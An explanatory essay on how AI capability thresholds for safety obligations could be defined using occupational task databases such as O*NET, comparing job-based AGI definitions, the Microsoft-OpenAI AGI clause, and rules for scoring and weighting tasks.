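# Building capability thresholds for AI governance from occupational task taxonomies

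## What a capability threshold is, and why jobs are proposed as the measure

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers specified safety obligations when a system reaches it. These obligations may include tighter security around the model, testing by outsiders, or a stop to further training. Large AI developers publish such thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks, in which a developer promises to take particular steps if a model reaches a specified level of ability. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold.

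Many of these thresholds concern one danger at a time. Amazon's framework, for example, covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research. A job-based definition instead describes a system's capability by the human jobs or work tasks it can perform, such as most jobs or the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic has used the latter as a threshold for its own models. Job-based definitions are common in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Most of them were written to name a goal or pose a forecasting question. A definition that triggers a duty has to meet a stricter standard, because someone must be able to show whether a system meets the definition even when others dispute it.

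### The four parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has a measure, a cut-off on that measure, an obligation that applies when a system reaches the cut-off, and a person or body who decides whether it has. The measure and the cut-off together are the trigger.

The measure is nearly always a stand-in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared for the state's governor, separates the theoretical construct that ought to bring more scrutiny from its practical operationalization, meaning whatever somebody can actually count. A regulator may worry about whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, but what the regulator can get hold of is a score on a set of biology problems. The cut-off then adds a distortion of its own, since most risks rise continuously and a threshold puts a hard line somewhere along the slope. (Early AI thresholds mostly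 drew the line at a quantity of training computation, which is at least easy to count.)

Thresholds differ in when their obligations take effect. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" threshold triggers obligations during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

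AI companies have often decided for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy in which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a model is far enough below a threshold. If they choose to go ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the directors.

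A proposal can leave out parts of a threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as the measure, and outlined an obligation for labs to show that they had enough safeguards before going past each limit. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

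### Five criteria for a usable trigger

A threshold can have all four parts and still rest on a poor trigger. The first question is validity, or whether the measurement tracks the ability that worries people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, warns that some systems might have dangerous capabilities in certain areas despite poor scores on general benchmarks. A trigger based on average scores across many school subjects would miss a model that knew little except virology.

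Reliability means that a second competent tester, measuring the same system, gets the same answer. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people. But they added that it might only be "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. Two testers with unequal prompting skill could therefore place the same system on opposite sides of a threshold. The effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and time, is called elicitation, and a threshold that leaves it unspecified is unreliable.

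Lead time is the interval between when an obligation is triggered and when the harm it guards against occurs, and it has to be longer than the obligation takes to carry out. Suppose a law required stronger security once AI had displaced a million workers. That would happen only after companies had released the system and employers had built it into their businesses, and by then a thief could already have copied the model. Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by what a system could do, regardless of deployment, because legal and social obstacles would otherwise distort the measurement. Defining it this way also increases lead time.

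Auditability means that people outside the company can see the evidence and check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access and could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers know what METR concluded and that evidence was redacted, but they cannot retrace most of the reasoning.

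The last criterion is resistance to gaming, meaning that a party with a stake in the result should not be able to change the measurement without changing the ability behind it. Pretraining loss, which perplexity expresses, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company subject only to a loss limit could therefore hold its loss steady and make its model more capable through reinforcement learning without exceeding the limit. Developers normally want high test scores because they sell models, but once a score brings duties, developers have a reason to want a low one.

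These criteria can conflict. If the tester publishes the questions, outsiders can check the grading and developers can train on the answers.

### Three definitions that refer to work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical condition for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This trigger is a forecast, which gives generous lead time but almost no reliability, because informed people disagree widely about such odds.

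The Charter does not specify how to measure "most" work. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 60 are cleaners who earn $20,000 a year, 30 are clerks who earn $50,000 and 10 are lawyers who earn $200,000. An AI system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers but cannot clean has mastered two of the three occupations, which account for 40% of the workers and 74% of the wage bill ($3.5 million of $4.7 million). The system is AGI if "most" is measured by occupations or wages, but not if it is measured by workers. The Charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 as a hint that physical work is excluded. They also object that economic value may leave out parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that it seems to require deployment, because a system that nobody uses produces no value.

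Their own scheme grades AI systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a tester would compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

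This definition is only partly based on jobs. It covers tasks that people value, at work or elsewhere, and the authors deliberately read "value" more widely than economic value. They connect it to employment by placing OpenAI's definition at about the "Exceptional" level and expecting job displacement to become a structural risk at "Expert". However, they offer no test, and they leave open which tasks count, whether some are compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. The required share of tasks is also unclear, because the definition requires "most" while a later passage on testing suggests a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. A system that mastered 60% of the tasks would meet only the first of these standards.

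The third definition is the tightest because it specifies a share of tasks, a date for the human baseline and a cost limit. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a survey of its standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. The question concerned a commercially available system able to "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

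What each definition still lacks becomes clearer when the three stand side by side.

| What a tester must know | OpenAI's Charter | Morris and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs | "Most" work, with no rule for counting it | No jobs as such; a wide range of non-physical tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation, but no list of them |
| Which tasks | No answer | Open, along with the share a system must master | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, but no list and no weights |
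| What quality | Better than "humans", without saying which humans | A percentile of skilled adults, but no agreed test | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025, but no method for grading the work |
| How much human help | "Highly autonomous", with no limit on help | A separate scale with six levels of autonomy | No answer |
| At what cost | No answer | No answer | Up to five times human labour, but no rule on whose wages or on the cost of checking the output |

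The Institute's version is precise, but that does not make it a good trigger for safety obligations. Because it covers "every" occupation, the milestone is not reached until a system meets the standard in the last one. A system could outdo nearly all professionals in virology, computer security and AI research and still fall short because it was mediocre at, for instance, negotiating with suppliers. That is tolerable in a forecasting question, but in a threshold it could remove the lead time altogether. The survey also treats the milestone as reached when more than half of the panel agree that it has been, and the Institute does not plan to measure anything.

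The choice of wording also moves the date by decades. The median expert on the panel, answering in April or May 2026, gave an 80% chance that the majority would agree before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. For the superforecasters, the year was 2047. Yet Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Some of that gap must be real disagreement about AI, but much of it probably comes from people using one name for different things.

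### A definition with money attached

The closest thing to a trial of a job-based trigger was a commercial contract. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI insisted that the exclusive rights to that technology revert to OpenAI once it achieved AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge, gives the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the Charter's almost word for word.

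*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a later agreement, made in 2023 and reported by the news site The Information at the end of 2024. It counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is far easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", although "able to generate" still leaves room for argument. But profit is a weak sign of general ability, let alone of danger, because a company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre assistant with a billion subscribers.

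In October 2025 the two companies tried a different fix. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20% of revenue, would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, what tests it would use or what standard of proof it would apply. The companies had settled the fourth part of the threshold, who decides, but left the panel to work out the measure.

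In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 without exclusivity. The announcement does not explicitly abolish the AGI clause, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the new wording as abolishing it, and it is hard to see what would still depend on the clause. There is no public record of OpenAI making a declaration for the panel to verify.

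One contract is weak evidence, and the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. Still, two parties with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake began with a job-based definition, tried a profit figure and then a panel, and ended with calendar dates and a cap. Reuters compares this with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. AI ability has no obvious equivalent of wind speed. The parties who define it may also prefer to leave the definition open. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub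 Pachocki, set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" at that point.

### The case for jobs, and the first doubt

Jobs are still proposed as the measure partly because paid work covers far more activities than the writers of any single benchmark would think to include, and employers pay for those activities because somebody needs the result. Morris and colleagues call for something similar, which they term ecological validity: testers should choose tasks that people value in the real world, even when other tasks would be easier to grade. Jobs are also easy to understand. Legislators and voters who have never heard of technical metrics such as perplexity know roughly what it would mean for a machine to do a junior accountant's work.

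Any test that reports "human level" has to specify which humans, and the main alternatives to job-based definitions use educated adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes as its standard the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and converts it into a score from 0 to 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI. Samples like these suit tests of memory or reasoning, but they are of little use for measuring professional skill. Most educated adults cannot do a virologist's work at all, so a system could beat every one of them at it and still be harmless. An occupation supplies a comparison group of people who do the work for a living and whose employers have already had to judge whether they do it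 well.

The first doubt is that occupational taxonomies were not designed to identify dangerous abilities. Governments compile these standard lists of occupations and their tasks to count workers, track wages and help people find employment. Morris and colleagues name deception and persuasion among the skills that a test of AGI might need to cover. Salespeople use persuasion, but no occupation consists of deceiving one's own supervisors about one's work. Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it learns a great deal of chemical engineering before it learns sound ethical reasoning. A trigger based on the share of jobs or tasks an AI can do ignores this order, so it could go off for a model that had mastered bookkeeping and travel booking but not for one that had mastered very little apart from chemistry.

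## How occupational databases divide jobs into tasks

Most researchers who compare AI with human jobs start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, tasks, skills and working conditions. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, examined 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. The database's main users are people choosing careers, agencies and colleges planning training, and employers making staffing decisions, according to a request to continue its surveys (O*NET, 2024). Anyone who bases a capability threshold on O*NET also adopts its division of work into tasks.

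### Occupations, tasks and activities

Each O*NET task statement is a sentence that describes one piece of work and belongs to exactly one occupation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses version 30.2 of the database, from February 2026, which has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks for version 31.0, the August release.

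O*NET's analysts connect similar tasks in different occupations by linking each task statement to one or more detailed work activities (DWAs), which are shorter descriptions that many occupations share. The studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed used 2,087 DWAs, along with two broader sets of 332 intermediate and 41 general activities. In a sample entry from O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs*, one task of adult-education teachers is to observe and evaluate students' work and suggest improvements. The analysts linked it to "Monitor student performance" and "Evaluate student work".

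Testing shared activities would take less work, since a tester could write about 2,000 tests, one for each detailed activity, instead of almost 19,000. But the descriptions of these activities omit the setting in which the work is done. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions". A worker in a casino's cash cage does this by handling banknotes, while an online merchant does it by confirming orders by email.

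### Who rates the tasks

Surveys supply the weights. Respondents first say whether a task is part of their job, and the percentage who say yes is the task's relevance. They rate its importance from 1 to 5 and its frequency in seven categories, from once a year or less to hourly or more. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines a task as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3, and as "supplemental" otherwise.

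For many occupations, O*NET samples businesses and then workers within them. Where workers are hard to reach, or the occupation is small or new, it recruits experts with at least five years' experience as workers, trainers or supervisors. It now uses experts more because response rates have fallen. O*NET aims for 20 completed responses to each questionnaire and may stop recruiting once it is sure of getting 15.

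Samples of that size may be good enough for career advice, but they are a weak basis for a legal threshold. With 20 respondents, and ignoring survey weights, a task's relevance is 70% if 14 people call it relevant and 65% if 13 do. The cutoff for core tasks lies between those figures, so one person's answer can determine whether a task is eligible to be core. Auditors can check how precise a rating is because O*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the sample size, a 95% confidence interval and a warning flag for low precision.

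O*NET updates its occupational data slowly. The schedule in its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows new survey data for about 100 occupations in a typical year, and at that pace a full round of updates takes roughly nine years. The August 2026 release was larger, with 208 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Some entries must still describe work as people did it before they had today's AI tools.

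An occupation's task list can also change even if the work stays the same. Before version 29.0, released in August 2024, O*NET kept a task on an occupation's list if at least 10% of respondents called it relevant. It then raised the minimum to 25%. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, this affected 466 tasks in 228 occupations, besides the 80 occupations that had new ratings anyway. The share of tasks an AI system could do in those occupations could have changed as a result. Anyone setting a threshold would have to specify which version of the database it uses and how to move to the next one.

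Regulators outside the United States have two main alternatives to O*NET, but neither includes its task ratings. ISCO-08, the International Labour Organization's classification, sorts jobs into 436 groups and gives each a short list of typical tasks. It covers the whole world but, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note, has less detail about tasks. ESCO, the European Commission's classification, places about 3,000 occupations under the ISCO groups and links each to essential and optional skills, but does not measure how often workers use them. A European tester wanting to weight tasks by time would have to run a survey or use American figures.

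### What a task statement leaves out

In the sample entries of O*NET's *Task Statements*, one task for survey researchers begins "Prepare and present summaries and analyses of survey data". The statement doesn't specify the difficulty, inputs or quality of the work, and the file has no fields for them. Someone turning the task into a test has to decide whether the data come from 200 people who answered every question or from 50,000 who skipped half of them. They also have to decide whether the AI system starts with a clean spreadsheet and a written brief or with a folder of files and a vague email, and what standard the finished work must meet.

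O*NET rates the level of a skill that an occupation requires. Speaking, for instance, has a level of 70 out of 100 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals. But O*NET has no equivalent rating for individual tasks.

Coordination and responsibility are missing too. Mouchel and colleagues note that a task that seems suitable for AI from its description may depend on physical access, real-time interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious outcomes. They tried to fill this gap by giving every task six scores from O*NET's surveys of working conditions, including the frequency of face-to-face discussion, the importance of accuracy and responsibility for other people's health and safety. But these scores also describe whole occupations, so a nurse's paperwork gets the same responsibility score as a nurse's handling of drugs.

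Putka and colleagues see a problem beyond the wording of task statements, which is that tasks are only part of job performance. Research on the subject distinguishes doing one's tasks from "contextual performance", which includes helping colleagues and cooperating with them. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance much less than tasks, though they have not measured this, and they suspect that task-based studies have overstated how far AI can automate or assist a job. The omission may also matter less for safety than for employment, since someone who steals a model to plan an attack does not need it for contextual performance.

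### Statements that contain several tasks

The task "Diagnose and repair heating systems", an example from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, combines diagnosis, which an AI system could do from a description of the fault, with manual repair. If a system gets the diagnosis right but cannot do the repair, a tester who has to give one mark cannot accurately record that result with a pass, a fail or a half.

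They address this by treating each link between a task and a detailed work activity as a separate unit. A chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems becomes three units: gathering information from patient histories, examining patients, and diagnosing conditions. Three language models then rated every unit for the reasoning it demands, its physical difficulty, and the legal or professional restrictions on it. The separation is imperfect even in this example, because the models gave diagnosis the same physical difficulty rating as examination.

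The method turns the database's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. Every task has at least one activity, so the 5,054 extra units come from at most 5,054 tasks, and at least 73% of tasks are not split. Some of these unsplit tasks are plainly compound. For example, another task of the adult-education teachers begins "Plan and conduct activities", but the analysts linked it only to "Plan educational activities", which leaves out conducting them.

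Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, went further and broke O*NET's tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each made of a verb and an object. This deals with compound statements but removes most of the context. A task about choosing banding methods to identify pairs of chromosomes becomes "Select method", which could describe a decision in almost any profession. (For AI research, the research group Epoch AI has written a finer task list of its own.)

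Splitting a task also leaves its parts without weights, because respondents report how often they do the whole task but not how they divide their time between, for example, diagnosis and repair.

### Turning task results into a job score

Suppose a tester has measured an AI system's success rate on each of the n tasks in a job. Let pᵢ be the success rate on task i and wᵢ the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The tester can then combine the results in several ways:

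- Weighted mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ
- Share above a bar = the sum of wᵢ for those tasks where pᵢ reaches the bar
- Product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Mouchel and colleagues use a weighted sum to turn their task ratings into occupation scores, and warn that a score is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. Multiplying the success probabilities of the tasks instead gives the probability that every task succeeds, if failures are independent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on similar multiplication, so that poor work on one task lowers the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

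A hypothetical job has four tasks that take up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the worker's time. An AI system succeeds at these tasks in 95, 90, 60 and 10% of attempts, respectively. A capability threshold applies once AI can do "75% of the job".

| Rule | Calculation | Score | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, weighted by time | 0.38 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.01 | 78% | Met |
| Share of time in tasks at or above an 80% bar | 40% + 30% | 70% | Missed |
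| Share of tasks at or above an 80% bar | 2 of 4 | 50% | Missed |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.10 | about 5% | Missed |

The system and the test results are the same in every row. The bar also matters. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the share of time would be 90% and the share of tasks exactly 75%, so both would meet the threshold.

The results differ so much because each rule is based on a different assumption about failure. The mean counts a 60% success rate as 60% of the task, which is reasonable if somebody can easily spot and redo the failures. The share of tasks above a bar suits an employer who will hand over a task only when the system does it reliably. The product suits a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result and nobody is there to correct it.

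Often, though, a person is there to help. If that person takes over the fourth task and always succeeds, the product of the success rates rises from 5% to 51%. If failures at the third task are also easy to detect, and the system gets three independent attempts, its success rate on that task rises to about 94% and the product to 80%. So a threshold based on the product means little unless it also specifies how much human help and how many attempts the test allows.

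The product also penalizes jobs with long task lists. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) puts the median occupation at 19 tasks. A system that succeeded at each of them 95% of the time would have a product of only 38%, and it would need about 98.5% on each to reach 75%. A safety trigger based on this rule might go off only when the system could do nearly everything, leaving very little lead time.

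The share of time spent on tasks above a success threshold also gives poor warning because it can stay flat while a system improves, then jump. In the example, success at the third task could rise from 60% to 79% without changing the share, but reaching 80% would raise the share from 70% to 90%. The measure is also easy to game. A developer who held the system's success at the first task down to 79% would cut the share to 30%, while the mean would fall only to 72%.

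It is unclear how closely real jobs resemble a chain. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think that most occupations, as employers now organise them, bundle tasks with similar requirements, so the hardest task may not hold back the rest by much. But they say this may change as AI speeds up some tasks and not others. Putka and colleagues doubt that performance in a job is simply the "sum of its parts", and some of the 16 indices they propose for O*NET are direct ratings of whole jobs.

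### Where the time weights come from

The example took the time spent on each task as given, but O*NET has no data on how long tasks last. Bouquet and Sheffi instead estimate each task's weight from how often workers do it. They convert each survey category into a number of occurrences a year, such as 24 for more than once a month, 260 for daily and 2,080 for hourly or more. They adjust for people who never do the task, then divide its expected occurrences by the total for the occupation. Only about 12,500 of the roughly 18,000 tasks in version 29.0 had the ratings they needed.

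Weighting tasks by frequency treats every occurrence as equally long, and Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that it may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. The error can be large. If an analyst spends five minutes each workday updating a log and eight hours, twice a month, on a difficult analysis, the log gets 92% of the weight by frequency (260 occurrences a year against 24) but 10% by hours (about 22 against 192). Research probably contains many long, infrequent tasks, so the method could underweight the work that a safety threshold most needs to cover.

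Some other researchers give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, which doesn't account for time. Others get the hours from a language model, so their threshold depends on an AI system's rough estimate of how long people spend on each task.

### Adding up occupations and leaving out physical work

A definition that refers to "most work" needs a second set of weights, across occupations. As in the earlier example of cleaners, clerks and lawyers, the result can depend on whether occupations are weighted by employment, by wages or equally. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the tasks that software built on language models could substantially speed up account for about 52% of the US wage bill but 42% of employment. These tasks would therefore meet a threshold of half of all work if occupations were weighted by wages, but not if they were weighted by employment.

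If every occupation is weighted equally, a capability score depends on how finely the classification divides the economy. O*NET adds more detailed occupations to the standard US classification in some areas, and each addition counts as much as any other occupation. Weighting by employment avoids this problem but gives small occupations almost no effect on the score. A system that could do everything microbiologists do would barely raise an employment-weighted score, even if that capability worried regulators.

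Many definitions also exclude physical work, which shrinks the denominator. Suppose the fourth task in the example, at which AI succeeds 10% of the time, is physical. Excluding it raises the weighted mean from 78% to 86% and the share of time above the 80% bar from 70% to 78%. The system now meets the 75% threshold, even though its performance on each task is unchanged.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40.2% of US working time goes to purely digital tasks that are within the reasoning ability of current AI and face no professional or legal barrier. Excluding physical tasks from the total would raise that share. The digital tasks would make up about 60% of the remaining time if physical tasks took up a third of all working time, and about 80% if physical tasks took up half.

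Anyone building a threshold also has to choose which physical work to exclude. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes every task in mainly physical occupations, even non-physical ones such as a builder's cost estimates, as well as the physical tasks in other occupations. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use five levels of physical difficulty, with purely digital work at the lowest level and tasks that involve perceiving or moving through a place at the second. Watching over a patient would count with a cut-off at the second level but not at the first. Either cut-off would exclude hands-on laboratory work from a threshold for biological risk. AI systems would probably reach that threshold earlier as a result, but it would omit the step at which an untrained attacker may be most likely to fail.

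## Ratings of which tasks AI can do

The easiest way to measure AI ability from a task list is to have someone read each task statement and judge whether AI could do the work. Researchers call the result an exposure rating. Raters don't have to run an AI system, so they can cover every occupation in O*NET, including those for which no test exists.

### From computerisation to exposure

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and trained a statistical classifier on them. According to *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026), the classifier used nine O*NET variables that represent obstacles to automation and gave each occupation a probability of computerisation.

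Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from abilities instead. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that they asked 2,000 online workers whether each of ten AI applications could be used for each of O*NET's 52 abilities. They then standardised the scores of 774 occupations to a mean of zero. The mean stays there however capable AI becomes, so the index can rank occupations but cannot show that AI has reached a given level.

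Most later work relies on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, released in 2023 by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether each task was "exposed", meaning that a tool built on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. The best-known result is that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found policy studies still using the 2023 scores in 2026, often without the limits the original paper set out.

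These rankings can become outdated. Gao and Huang compared the indices and found that hands-on work with tools was among the most exposed work in 2013 and is now among the least, while planning and design moved the other way. They caution that part of the reversal reflects what each period counted as automation. Even so, a regulator who had used the 2013 ratings to choose which jobs to monitor would have chosen the wrong ones.

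### The rubric on one task

One task of tax preparers is preparing returns for individuals and small businesses. Suppose a return takes four hours. If a general chatbot could cut that to two hours or less at the same quality, the task is rated E1 (direct exposure) and scores 1. If that would require additional software, such as a tool linked to the client's accounts, the task is rated E2 and scores 0.5. E3 covers tasks where the tool must also understand images, such as scanned receipts, and also scores 0.5. If the best available help still leaves two and a half hours of work, the task is rated E0 and scores 0, even though AI saves an hour and a half.

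The rubric measures whether AI speeds up a person's work. A job made up entirely of E1 tasks would score 100% even if AI could not finish any of them alone and people still worked half of today's hours. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how fully tasks could be automated, using a separate scale, but most later studies use the time-saving scores.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, treat the two ideas separately. They split each task into about five subtasks, which for the tax return include computing taxable income, talking to the client and authorising the return. Three AI models then rated how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether it could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage for reasons such as trust or legal authority. The second rating is the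 closest to what a threshold on autonomous work would have to measure. It rose most with the arrival of AI agents, which act through software over many steps, whereas the human advantage had shrunk most with the earlier chatbots and reasoning models. But the paper's headline score averages all three ratings, which again hides the difference.

### What experts agreed on

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked AI and robotics researchers which tasks AI can do. Kalamova reports two exploratory studies in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated their confidence that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25. The tasks came from German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. The computer scientists met a week later to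 discuss their answers.

The 12 experts reached what the chapter calls full consensus on nine tasks, four that AI could do and five that it could not. Consensus required only seven of them to agree. One expert's confidence averaged 30% across the same 13 tasks and another's averaged 73%, so a smaller panel could have reached quite different results depending on who was on it.

The wording of the tasks may also have affected the ratings. Experts were 19% confident about giving a client a chemical wave, which the materials described at length, and 35% confident about a manicure, which got a short description. Kalamova notes that the manicure may just be easier. But the experts complained of having to guess, for example when a task involved making a 3D model of a part and didn't specify whether the part was a cup or a car.

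In September 2022 the OECD had experts rate nine of the tasks again using different questions. They rated AI on the capabilities each task requires, such as fine motor skills or understanding language, and rated how much of each capability a human would need. The results were similar to the earlier ones for only some of the tasks. Two months of AI progress can hardly explain the differences, and the experts blamed vague categories and a scale that didn't make clear what "human-level" meant. ChatGPT was released that November, and in later meetings the experts thought it could handle some of the subtasks they had marked as moderately hard.

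### AI models as raters

The first OECD study collected at most 156 ratings of whole tasks. Mouchel and colleagues collected about 263,000 by using seven AI models as raters. With AI raters, researchers can cover every task and repeat the exercise with one choice changed to see how much the results depend on it.

Ratings of which tasks AI can do depend a great deal on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and found agreement as low as 57%. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's account of the same study, adds that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlate.

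Other studies found much better agreement on rank order. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the task scores of any two models correlate at 0.87 to 0.91. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* reports agreement of 0.913 among three models, where 1 is perfect, though two of the three came from OpenAI. Finer scales probably explain much of the gap, since Dominski and colleagues average many small judgements while the 2023 rubric puts each task into one of a few classes. Easy cases also raise agreement, because any sensible rater would score programmers above roofers.

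A capability threshold depends on the level of the scores, however, and this differs between models in every study that reports it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three models, which each scored between 42.8 and 43.9% of tasks at zero. On the remaining tasks, one model's average was 59.6 out of 100 and the others' about 52. In the study by Dominski and colleagues, the GPT model gave the highest scores for AI as it was before chatbots and the lowest for agents, and the Claude model did the reverse. Their estimates therefore differed most on how much the latest systems had added, which makes progress harder to track.

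The following results all describe the same work. Within each row, only the choice in the first column changes.

| Choice | What the study counts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model rates (Yin and colleagues) | Exposed share of the average job's tasks | 14% | 51% |
| Which model rates (Yin and colleagues) | Share of occupations at high risk | 3% | 51% |
| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks, from none to full (Mouchel and colleagues) | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, by the 2023 ratings | 5.5 million | 74.1 million |
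| Whether raters get background material (Mouchel and colleagues) | The same, by seven newer models | 39.0 million | 69.0 million |
| Rule for combining task scores (*Digitised workflows*) | "Newly exposed" occupations, at a median cut-off | 36 | 57 |

The figures in the third row range from roughly 4% to 57% of the workforce. If an obligation applied once half of all workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5, the 2023 ratings would already have triggered it with full credit for tasks that need additional software. With the usual half credit, the share is about 28%, too low to trigger it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit is right, because the choice is about how far unbuilt software should count as present ability.

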